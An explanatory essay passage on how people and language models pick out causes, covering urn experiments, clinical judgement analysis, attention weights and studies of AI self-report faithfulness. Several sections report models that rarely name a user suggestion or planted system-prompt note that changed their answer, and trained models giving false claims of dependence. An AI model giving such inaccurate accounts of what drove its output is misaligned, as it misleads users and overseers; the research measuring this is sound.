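*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) tested this account in more detail. In the game it used, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from the first and a blue ball from the second. He gets both and wins. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused him to win. The chances of drawing green and of drawing blue each took ten values from 10% to 100%, which made 100 versions of the game. In a second experiment, either ball was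 enough to win. About a thousand people took part in each experiment and gave roughly 5,000 ratings.

The main pattern held up. A rarer green ball got higher ratings when Joe needed both balls and lower ratings when he needed only one. As blue balls became more common, ratings for green rose when Joe needed both but fell slightly when either was enough, a decrease the formula does not predict.

Across the 100 versions, the formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. An older measure, P(win given green) − P(win), did equally well in the first. In this game, that measure equals green's effect alone when missing draws are replaced with random ones. But it did much worse in the second experiment, where it wrongly predicts higher ratings for a rarer green ball.

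None of the tested theories predicted how people would rate a draw whose result was certain. In the first experiment, when every ball in the first box was green, the average rating for green fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.41 to 0.44 that the trend in the other versions suggested. People seem to treat something that was bound to happen as a background condition, much as they treat the oxygen in a forest fire.

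These ratings measure how strongly people agree with a statement, which may differ from how much of a cause they think something was. Morris and colleagues chose the wording partly because "how much of a cause" is unusual English. Some philosophers deny that the causes of a single event come in degrees, but *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews the psychological research and argues that people do think of them that way.

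### Imagining how else things could have gone

Quillien (2020) proposed a different model, which Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, developed further. It has two steps:

1. People imagine many ways that the situation could have gone, favouring those that are likely and those that are close to what actually happened.
2. They rate a factor by how closely the outcome varies with it across these imagined situations. In simple cases, this is the correlation between the factor and the outcome.

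For the first step, each event keeps its actual result with probability s, and otherwise we draw it again at random. If Joe drew green and the chance of green was p, we imagine him drawing green with probability

s + (1 − s) × p.

Setting s = 0.73 gave the best fit to Quillien and Lucas's experiments. With this value, if one ball in ten is green and four in ten are blue, we imagine green in about 76% of rounds and blue in about 84%.

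We can compare this model with the earlier definitions by calculating the scores for Joe's two balls.

| | Green (both needed) | Blue (both needed) | Green (either enough) | Blue (either enough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the but-for test | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sufficient by itself | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value, random redraws | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
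| Necessity–sufficiency formula | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correlation model | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The definitions in the first three rows treat green and blue the same, because the two balls play the same role in the rules and these definitions ignore how likely each was to be drawn. If we replace missing draws with random ones, the Shapley value is higher for the rarer ball when both are needed, and people also rate that ball higher. But when either ball is enough, the Shapley value is the same for both, whereas people rate the more common one higher. Only the last two rows match people's ratings in both games.

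The correlation model also predicts that when either ball is enough, green's rating will fall as blue becomes more common, which is what Morris and colleagues found. Quillien and Lucas report that the model fits a range of other data, including people's ratings of how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 caused his victory. They claim only that people's judgements come out as if they had run through hundreds of imagined situations, not that people literally do this.

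### When no single draw was needed

In Joe's game, the two models mostly agree about which ball should rank higher. To find a case where the models disagree, Quillien and Lucas had a player draw from four urns and win with at least three coloured balls. In two urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew a coloured ball from all four, so no single draw was necessary and each fails the but-for test. Each draw also has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and, with a fixed baseline, a Shapley value of 1/4. Yet the 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 out of 9 on average and the likely ones 5.35. The correlation model predicts this order, and the necessity–sufficiency formula predicts the reverse.

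But people don't always favour the least likely event. In the next game, a player needed two coloured balls from three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5%, 50% and 95%. The player again drew a coloured ball from every urn. People rated the 50% urn highest, at 6.52, followed by the 5% urn at 5.52 and the 95% urn at 5.12. In many imaginable rounds, the 95% urn gives a coloured ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the 50% urn decides the result. A Shapley value with random redraws comes close to this ranking, but puts the 5% urn first, at 0.25, and the 50% urn second, at 0.23.

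Another group saw a round of the same game in which the 95% urn gave a black ball. The player then needed both of the other draws, and the 5% urn scored higher than the 50% urn (7.65 to 6.36). The rules and probabilities were the same, so the order must have changed because of what happened in that round. In this sense, participants were judging the particular round rather than giving each urn a general weight.

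A third game has the same structure as the benefits assistant. Players drew from one urn with orange balls and two urns with purple balls, and they needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball to win. The orange ball corresponds to the applicant's record, and the purple balls correspond to the two copies of the rule. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 95% for the orange urn, 90% for one purple urn and 5% for the other.

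| Draw | Rating when all three urns gave a coloured ball | Rating when the 90% purple urn gave a black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 7.44 | 6.95 |
| Purple, 90% urn | 6.17 | – |
| Purple, 5% urn | 4.11 | 7.57 |

When the player drew both purple balls, participants ranked the orange ball first, as both the but-for test and the Shapley value predict. But neither purple ball got the lowest possible rating, although the player could have won with just one of them. Participants also rated the two purple balls differently, whereas the Shapley value with a fixed baseline treats them the same. When the unlikely purple ball was the only purple ball drawn, it became necessary, and its rating rose above that of the orange ball. Here the necessity–sufficiency formula fitted the average ratings better than the correlation model did, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80, so neither model fits better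 in every case.

### Backups and pairs

The agent described earlier read one copy of the rule and never opened the other. Quillien and Lucas tested a similar case with a game like pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right, and a second flipper on that side sends it into a bucket, which wins the game. The flipper on the other side never touches the ball, but its position made a large difference to people's judgments. The 357 participants rated how far they agreed that the player won because of the direction the top flipper sent the ball. The average rating was 7.11 if the ball would have missed on the other side and 4.95 if it would have gone in there too.

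Participants were therefore considering more than the path of the ball. They also seem to have considered more than the but-for test, which alone should have put the second rating near the bottom of the scale. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, separates these considerations. In its model of collisions, a cause can make a difference to whether the outcome happened or to how it happened, and it can also be sufficient or robust. One overall rating may combine several of these.

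People also rate combinations of factors in ways we can't predict from their ratings of single factors. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, repeated the game with the 5%, 50% and 95% urns and asked 356 people to rate both single draws and pairs of draws. People rated the 5% and 95% draws about equally on their own, but they rated the pair of 50% and 95% clearly higher than the pair of 5% and 50%. Adding or averaging the single ratings would give both pairs about the same rating. Sufficiency doesn't explain the difference either, since any two coloured balls were enough to win.

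Picking out one factor as the cause can tell a listener something about how the outcome depends on all the factors. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the hidden rule behind the outcomes of random draws. Those who also learned which draw someone had picked out as the cause came closer to the rule than those who saw only the outcomes, and closer than those who received other explanations of which draws were causally relevant.

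Participants in the experiments with urns and boxes were asked whether someone won "because" of a draw or whether a draw "caused" the win, but not which draw "mattered most" or was "most important". People would probably answer both kinds of question similarly, but the work on flats gives some reason for caution, since "important" can also refer to a general weight.

### Do people know their own weights?

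Participants in these games judged someone else's win and knew the rules. When a doctor explains their own decision, nobody can look up the rule they followed. Researchers can estimate it by asking the doctor to judge many patient descriptions that vary in facts such as pain and mobility, then fitting a regression to find the weights that best predict the judgements. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a protocol for a study of this kind, notes that such a formula can predict a doctor's judgements accurately and show which facts affected them. It does not necessarily show what the doctor was thinking.

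*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used this method with general practitioners in Ireland who judged patients with chronic back pain. On average, the formulas accounted for 78% of the variation in the doctors' ratings of severity and 71% of the variation in their ratings of future disability risk. Current pain and mobility counted for more in judgements of severity, and the patient's motivation counted for more in judgements of future risk. So if a doctor says that pain mattered most, we need to know which judgement they mean.

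We could test whether doctors know their own weights by comparing the weights they state with the regression, but a mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean that a doctor was wrong. Suppose that pain has a weight of 0.6 in a doctor's severity ratings and mobility has a weight of 0.3, with both measured in standard deviations from the average patient. The next patient has average pain but mobility two standard deviations worse than average, so pain adds nothing to the rating and mobility adds 0.6. If the doctor says that mobility mattered most for this patient, they are right, even though pain has twice the weight in the regression.

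A match wouldn't prove that the doctor had any special insight either, because a colleague who knows how doctors usually assess back pain might have named the same weights without seeing any of the doctor's decisions. In a fair test, researchers would therefore ask about a particular judgement, specify what "mattered" means, and check whether the doctor's answer is more accurate than the colleague's.

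## Which definition do language models' own reports match?

Researchers can rerun a language model's prompt with a single input changed, whereas they have to estimate a doctor's rule from many past judgements because they can't rerun a consultation the same way. They ask the model for an output and a self-report, which is its own statement of which inputs influenced that output, then change the inputs and run the prompt again. To mark the self-report right or wrong, they need a standard for what counts as influence, and most have chosen some form of necessity.

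### One ranking, two tests

Pawar and colleagues scored the same reports for both necessity and sufficiency. In the advisor task, each model received 100 invented client profiles with 18 fields and chose from a fixed list of 13 financial advisors. In the other task, the model rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky segments, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak attempt (text meant to bypass a model's safety rules). In both tasks, the model also ranked the three factors that had most influenced its output, chosen from a fixed list.

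Four of the paper's eight models are the same model, GPT-5.4, with different amounts of reasoning. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

To score a factor's necessity, the researchers changed only that factor, ran the prompt three times and recorded how often the output changed. In the advisor task they swapped the field's value for a very different one, and in the risk task they deleted the segment. To score its sufficiency, they kept that factor, blanked out the other 17 fields (or deleted the other risky segments) and recorded how often the output stayed the same.

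This test is weaker than strict sufficiency because it replaces the other inputs only with blanks, not with other values. It also doesn't account for the model's default answer. If a model would recommend the same advisor for a completely blank profile, a field it ignores can still get a perfect sufficiency score.

The researchers then used a rank correlation to compare the order in which the model had cited the three factors with the order of the factors' scores. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a reversed order and 0 on average for a random order. With three factors, swapping two neighbours in a perfect match gives 0.5.

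| Task | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 0.349 | 0.354 |
| Rating prompt risk | 0.431 | 0.580 |

The stated order therefore contains only some information about both. Neither definition matches it better for advisors, where it is closer to necessity in four of the eight models and to sufficiency in the other four. For prompt risk, it is closer to sufficiency in all eight.

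That second result calls for caution because the two columns cover different sets of responses. A response drops out of a column if its three factors all have the same score there. This probably matters for sufficiency in the risk task, where single segments rarely reproduced the original rating. The third-cited segment did so only 4% of the time on average. Counting GPT-5.4 four times also affects the averages a little. If we count it once, the advisor figures become 0.345 for necessity and 0.304 for sufficiency.

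The models also differ a lot. Haiku 4.5's order had almost no relation to necessity in the risk task (0.014), while Gemini's matched sufficiency fairly well (0.755). Sonnet 5's order had the same correlation with necessity in both tasks (0.57), but its correlation with sufficiency was 0.27 in the advisor task and 0.70 in the risk task. So we can't assume that a model's reports match the same definition of importance in every task.

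No single order could have matched both tests closely, because the tests rank the factors differently. Among the three cited factors, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35 for advisors, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.87 for prompt risk. The reports also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated a prompt, about a quarter of the positions in the three-factor list held a different factor.

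### The factors that the models left out

A model can correctly rank the three fields it cites and still omit a stronger one. In 57.6% of advisor responses, at least one uncited field scored higher for necessity than the weakest cited field. The rate for sufficiency was 58.1%. For prompt risk, the rates were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency.

The advisor rates look worse partly because a client has 15 uncited fields, while a prompt with three or four risky segments usually leaves one uncited or none. The highest of 15 scores also tends to be an overestimate when each score comes from three runs. Even so, the highest-scoring uncited field had an average necessity of 0.70, close to the first-cited field (0.73) and well above the third-cited field (0.48).

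The models' reports look better when whole sets of fields are compared. The three cited fields had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest uncited fields. This slight advantage counts in the reports' favor because the researchers picked the uncited fields with hindsight. An operator could reasonably treat the three cited fields as influential, but not as the three most influential.

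More reasoning helped with choosing which factors to cite, at least by the sufficiency test. In the advisor task, GPT-5.4 omitted a more sufficient field in 76% of responses with reasoning turned off, and in 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

The models did much better at citing the fields that matter in general. Across the 18 client fields, how often the models cited a field correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity and 0.808 with its average sufficiency. These correlations are high partly because averaging over 100 clients removes most of the chance variation. But they are also what we would expect if the models report what usually matters when people choose a financial advisor, rather than what decided this client's case. Different models also tended to rank the fields they had both cited in a similar order.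 A model might produce much of its list from general knowledge, like the colleague who names a doctor's weights without having seen any of the doctor's decisions.

General knowledge can also mislead. In the risk task, the models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests affected the ratings most by both tests, followed by requests for illegal advice. Someone who used the citations to decide which risks to watch would start with jailbreak attempts instead of harmful requests. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may name the category that seems most critical.

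### The prompt asked for both tests

We can't infer from these results what a model means by "influenced" when the word is left undefined. In both tasks, the model was instructed to consider whether the outcome would change if the factor were different (necessity) and whether the factor would determine the outcome by itself (sufficiency). The instructions didn't specify which should take priority when the two conflict. A match with either test therefore partly measures how well the model followed instructions.

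The instructions don't seem to have been enough to make the model order its list by necessity. The researchers also tried four prompts that gave the model a procedure for building or checking the list, including one that had it imagine the altered inputs first, but none consistently brought the order closer to necessity.

### Did the answer depend on the user's suggestion?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Did the Model Use That?*, covering one piece of information at a time. They gave models trivia questions with a suggestion, such as a user saying they think the answer is X but aren't sure. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone.

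The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as

- influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four runs without it;
- non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion.

They left out the rare cases where it was two out of four. This is the but-for test with a small restriction. If a wrong suggestion leads the model to a third answer, the suggestion counts as non-influential even though it changed the output.

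Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions twice, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the model named the suggestion when it was influential, and how often it left the suggestion out when it wasn't. A model would score 0.50 by always naming the suggestion, never naming it, or guessing. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

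| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Most models rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. Another removal-based definition of "depended on" probably doesn't explain this. If we hold the question fixed and there is only one suggestion, we can only compare the output with it to the output without it. The suggestion's effect alone, its leave-one-out effect and its Shapley value are then all the same number. If the suggestion turned the answer into X, failing to mention it is a mistake under all three definitions.

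Naming a suggestion that made no difference is harder to judge, because a model might take "depends on" to include information that merely agrees with its answer. Zhou and colleagues tried stating the criterion to smaller open models, but this helped very little. When they added that the model should name information only if the answer would change without it, Qwen3-8B went from 0.49 to 0.51 and Qwen3-14B fell from 0.80 to 0.72. A longer instruction that spelled out the removal test gave 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.76 for Qwen3-14B. They didn't try these instructions on the frontier models, so some of those models' false attributions may still come from reading the question differently.

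### Training on removal labels

Training did work. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own responses, replaced the final line of each with the correct one according to the removal test, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On 105 test questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached between 0.85 and 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the model learned the format but nothing about influence, the score stayed at 0.50.

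The 0.86 partly reflects a shortcut. Models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion has swayed them, so a rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the three main models and three question sets. Among answers that match the suggestion, the rule is useless because it names the suggestion every time. For these answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 on the test questions and from 0.52 to 0.74 on the larger set of 1,708.

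Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a suggestion had been influential, using only the question and the suggested answer. Given a random pair of one influential and one non-influential case, the classifier ranked them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the model's own report raised this to 87%. When the classifier was also told whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 91% without the report, and the report added only about three points. The trained model's reports therefore contain some information that the question doesn't, but influence can often be predicted without them, because a plausible suggestion on a hard question is likely to be influential.

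The models didn't learn necessity as a general idea either. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B got worse at reporting the influence of a search tool's output, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none". After training on four kinds of information, it improved on all four and on two kinds it had not been trained on. But it still failed when a note in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, contained a planted answer. With one version of the note, the model gave the planted answer almost every time but named the note in only 2% of the cases where the note had been influential.

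### Enough but not needed

Even after training, Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 responses. Annotators examined 50 cases in which the model reported being influenced by information that was non-influential under the removal test. In 48 of them, the model would have given the same answer without that information, and in 33 of those 48, all four runs without it had produced that answer.

All 48 are errors under necessity, but they may not be under other definitions. If we treat the model's own knowledge as a second input that could have been missing, then a correct suggestion and that knowledge could each have been enough to produce the answer. This would be a case of overdetermination, like the two copies of the rule, and the Shapley value would split the credit equally between the suggestion and the knowledge.

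Because we can't delete a model's knowledge of a fact, we look instead at questions where it lacks that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues report results for the untrained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions when the suggestion was correct. The table leaves out 38 questions on which the model's own answers were mixed or unusable.

| Model's answer without the suggestion | Questions | Right answer with the suggestion |
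|---|---|---|
| Right | 341 | 334 |
| Wrong | 121 | 93 |

The model answered 427 questions correctly with the suggestion, and 93 of those answers depended on it, so Pearl's probability of necessity is 93/427, or 0.22. The model got 121 questions wrong without the suggestion, and adding it fixed 93 of them, so the probability of sufficiency is 93/121, or 0.77. A correct suggestion was usually enough to fix a wrong answer, though it was seldom needed, so crediting it would often be fair if "relied on" means that the suggestion was enough.

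That defence doesn't work in these 48 cases, because the researchers had trained the model to end its reports with the words "I would not have given this answer without it". That is an explicit claim of necessity, and it was false. A plain "I relied on your suggestion" would have been ambiguous.

Some of the 48 are also less clear-cut than their labels. When three of the four runs without the information gave the same answer, the trained model wrongly credited the information 40% of the time, compared with 16% when all four did. In the three-out-of-four cases, the information may well have made the answer more likely, and a leave-one-out score based on probabilities would then be small but not zero. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it did not recognise a phrase in the question and used the search result, even though it usually found the answer without searching.

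Training on removal labels also teaches a model to overlook redundant inputs, as the but-for test does. An assistant trained this way on our benefits example would learn to name the applicant's record but neither copy of the rule. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with two pieces of information, but the pieces supported conflicting answers. They point out that detecting pieces that matter only jointly would require running the model without various combinations of them.

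### What other studies use as their standard

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) also uses necessity, but tests it by inserting a word instead of removing one. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful or to take credit. The test then adds "secretly" before "stayed late". The model's explanation should mention "secretly" if and only if the insertion flips the answer. The paper scores a model by the correlation between answer flips and mentions of the inserted word.

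Before training, the correlations were close to zero. Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning inputs that flipped its decision and for leaving out those that didn't. For inserted words, the correlation rose to 0.54 for a Llama model and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. They computed the training labels only once, from the model before training, and acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards those labels rather than from more honest explanations.

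They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed the decision. The correlation between those answers and the truth reached about 0.54, but the same models still failed to mention the words when asked to explain themselves. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge suggestions in its private reasoning. It did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the line shown to the user stayed at 0.50. A poor self-report therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about what influenced it, because that information may appear only in another format.

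In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked explicitly about necessity. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen did so 58.1% of the time, so Qwen explained itself better than the Llama model did. The trained copy of Qwen was describing the original, which the researchers left unchanged.

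*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) compares models' reports with regression weights, a standard that is none of the four definitions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor space, using randomly generated weights that never appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated the weights the models had learned by fitting a regression to new choices, and asked the models to state their weights. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. It was about zero for the original models, which had not seen the choices, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

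These weights describe general importance, so a model could report them perfectly and still not name the attribute that decided a particular choice, as with the person who cared more about rent but chose a flat for its size. Of the four definitions, the weight is closest to local sensitivity, because in a weighted sum of attributes, each weight is the gradient for its attribute.

This may partly explain why Plunkett and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about self-reports than Zhou and colleagues do. Plunkett's team asked for general weights and scored the answers against general weights. The models may be better at reporting general weights, as the citation frequencies in the advisor task also suggest. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't be sure.

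Two more studies use other kinds of standard. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) treats the output of an attribution method as the right answer, so its standard uses whatever definition of importance that method uses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. An explanation can pass that test by describing the model's general criteria, even if it misidentifies the deciding factor in the original case.

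### The same explanations under several definitions

None of these studies scores one set of reports against all four definitions. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. They then used two attribution methods, LIME and a form of integrated gradients, to score how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation. They rated an explanation highly if its scores ranked the words similarly to the answer's scores. They also ran some checks with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

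When Admoni and colleagues trained a model to write explanations that scored well under one attribution method, the explanations mostly did not improve under the others. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures on average. On this evidence, LIME's top-ranked explanation is almost no help in predicting which one integrated gradients will rank first.

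However, this method does not check an explanation's content. Suppose a model writes, "I ignored the user's suggestion." The suggestion is a large part of why the model wrote that sentence, so an attribution method should give the suggestion a high score for the explanation. If the suggestion also changed the answer, the explanation's scores would closely match the answer's, and the explanation would pass even though it is false.

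The study by Pawar and colleagues can take us a little further than they took it themselves. Consider a prompt with exactly three risky segments, and let v(S) be the probability that the risk rating stays the same when we keep only the segments in S. Keeping one segment is the sufficiency test, and deleting one segment is the necessity test. Together with the original prompt, these tests cover every set except the empty one. If we put the scores into the Shapley formula, segment i gets

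φᵢ = ½ × (necessity of i + sufficiency of i) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for all three segments. Ranking the segments by Shapley value is therefore the same as ranking them by the average of their necessity and sufficiency scores.

Pawar and colleagues report how well the stated order matches this average, but only as a descriptive summary. In the risk task, the mean correlation across the eight models is 0.54, compared with 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. The average only approximates the Shapley value because some prompts had four segments, for which the formula also needs runs with each pair of segments. The comparison can't be extended to the advisor task, where 18 fields have over 260,000 subsets.

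Local sensitivity is the hardest of the four to add, since the companies behind these models don't provide gradients. The nearest substitute is the mild replacement that Pawar and colleagues tried on two Claude models. For prompt risk, mild replacement showed no difference between the factors cited first, second and third. For advisors, where a mild replacement might move a client's income to the neighbouring bracket, the first-cited field still changed the recommendation more often than the fields cited later. It did so 41% of the time, compared with 57% under a drastic replacement.

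## What does a model claim when it says that it "focused on" something?

Suppose the benefits assistant answers "eligible" and adds, "I focused on the applicant's record." Researchers can mark a report that an answer "depended on" an input by removing the input. "Focused on" is harder to mark, because it can also describe how the model read the prompt. The sentence could mean that

- the assistant processed the record more than the rest of the prompt;
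- the answer needed the record;
- the record was enough for the answer;
- a small change to the record would have changed the answer;
- the record earned most of the credit;
- the record is a good reason for the answer, whatever caused the answer.

The prompt contains two copies of the rule (A and B) and the record (C). The table compares the sentence with a similar one about A. The row on small changes uses the version of the assistant with dials.

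| Reading | "I focused on the record" (C) | "I focused on the first copy of the rule" (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Processed more | unknown | unknown |
| Needed | true | false |
| Enough | false | false |
| Small change matters | true | false |
| Most of the credit | true (2/3) | false (1/6) |
| Good reason | true | true |

The sentence about the record is true on most readings, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the record settled the matter. The sentence about A is clearly true only if it is read as a justification.

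"Focused on" also suggests that one input mattered more than the others. If we delete B, the answer needs both A and C, and each gets half the credit. "I focused on the record" is then true if it means that the answer needed the record, but none of the four definitions supports the suggestion that the record mattered more than the rule.

### Focus without use

The first row says "unknown" because the value function contains nothing about how much work the assistant did on each passage.

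The amount of work someone puts into an input can differ from how much it influences their decision. Suppose a caseworker spends twenty minutes on a list of exceptions, finds that none applies, and approves the claim. They focused on the list, but they would have approved the claim without it. They may also have only glanced at a date of birth that decided the case.

Saying that you "focused on" an input suggests that it affected your decision, but doesn't guarantee it. The caseworker can say "I focused on the list, but it made no difference" without contradicting themselves, whereas "my decision depended on the list, but it made no difference" is a contradiction.

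### Attention weights

Language models have a component called attention, which might seem to show what a model focused on. A model contains many attention heads. At each step, a head gives every earlier token a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds up the tokens' "value vectors" vⱼ, which carry the information it passes on:

output of the head = Σ αⱼvⱼ.

Researchers often display attention weights as a heatmap over the text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention shows importance, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

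Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gradients and leave-one-out effects usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention. In one negative review, most of the attention was on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace moved that attention to "was", and the prediction stayed the same. They suggest that the network had already mixed information from the whole review into each position, so a weight on "was" may also reflect other words. In a simpler network without this mixing, attention agreed with gradients much better.

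Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. But two inputs can each be enough, as with A and B, so a second set of weights that gives the same output doesn't prove the first set wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply similarly that attention offers an explanation, but not the only one. They also object that Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights by hand for each text, whereas a real model has to compute its weights.

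Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the differences were smaller than with hand-set weights. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that looked at each word separately. At spotting diabetes in hospital notes, this network scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.75 with the original model's weights and 0.50 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show which words caused a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accept the finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures.

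Later work on language models gives a clearer reason not to equate an input's attention weight with how much the model uses it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a large Llama model went to a marker that opens the text. In a head they examined in another model, this marker had the shortest value vector. A large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. They argue that attending to the marker lets a head change almost nothing when the pattern it responds to is absent.

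If "I focused on" meant "I gave the most attention weight to", the correct answer would usually be that marker, which is not what someone asking about a benefits decision wants to know.

The marker still matters, however. When Barbero and colleagues removed it, a small change of wording elsewhere in the prompt affected the model's internal representations more, because the heads spread their attention over the other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent evidence that such markers carry information about the whole input. Removing an input can therefore change a lot even when the input contributes little through a head.

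Raising an input's attention weight doesn't reliably make a model use that input more, either. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made small language models give 16% to 24% more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Overall, the models used their context no better, although adding commas at clause boundaries did help.

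Attention can still be evidence of which text a model used, if we know which heads to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a model a report of a football game and asked about the shortest field goal. One head attended to the three field-goal distances that the answer mentioned, while others attended to apparently unrelated text. The researchers learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random deletions per example. On new examples, the weighted attention predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that make many deletions for every example. A plain average over heads did poorly on one of the models. So attention predicted use here only after the researchers had measured use by deleting text.

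*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends a stronger link between attention and prediction. It isolates the part of the attention weights that affects the output, and argues that this part gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the prediction. The claim is about these filtered weights, so it doesn't extend to a heatmap of the raw weights.

### Reports from a simplified model of attention

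People also report what they focused on, though they can't observe the signals in their own brains. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is one account of where such reports come from. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition between signals, in which the winners have more influence on memory and behaviour. They propose that the brain controls this competition using a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it uses a rough model of the body to move an arm. The schema leaves out the mechanism and represents attention as a kind of mental grasp of an object. In their theory, this is why people say they are aware of things.

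Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, sets out the steps between a process and a claim about it:

1. The process takes place.
2. The brain builds a simplified representation of it.
3. That representation informs the person's thoughts.
4. The thoughts lead to speech.

Without the second step, the person can't report the process. For example, blood flows through the brain in a complex pattern, but as far as we know nobody can introspect on it. A report can still be wrong when the second step is present, because the representation is always a simplification. Graziano and Webb cite people with blindsight, who say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can identify objects there more often than chance. They think they are guessing, although the objects influence their answers.

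On this theory, a person can correctly report what they attended to and still be wrong about how they used it. The caseworker's schema could correctly represent that the list of exceptions held their attention for twenty minutes without representing what they would have decided without the list. To report that, they would have to imagine the case without the list or remember similar cases.

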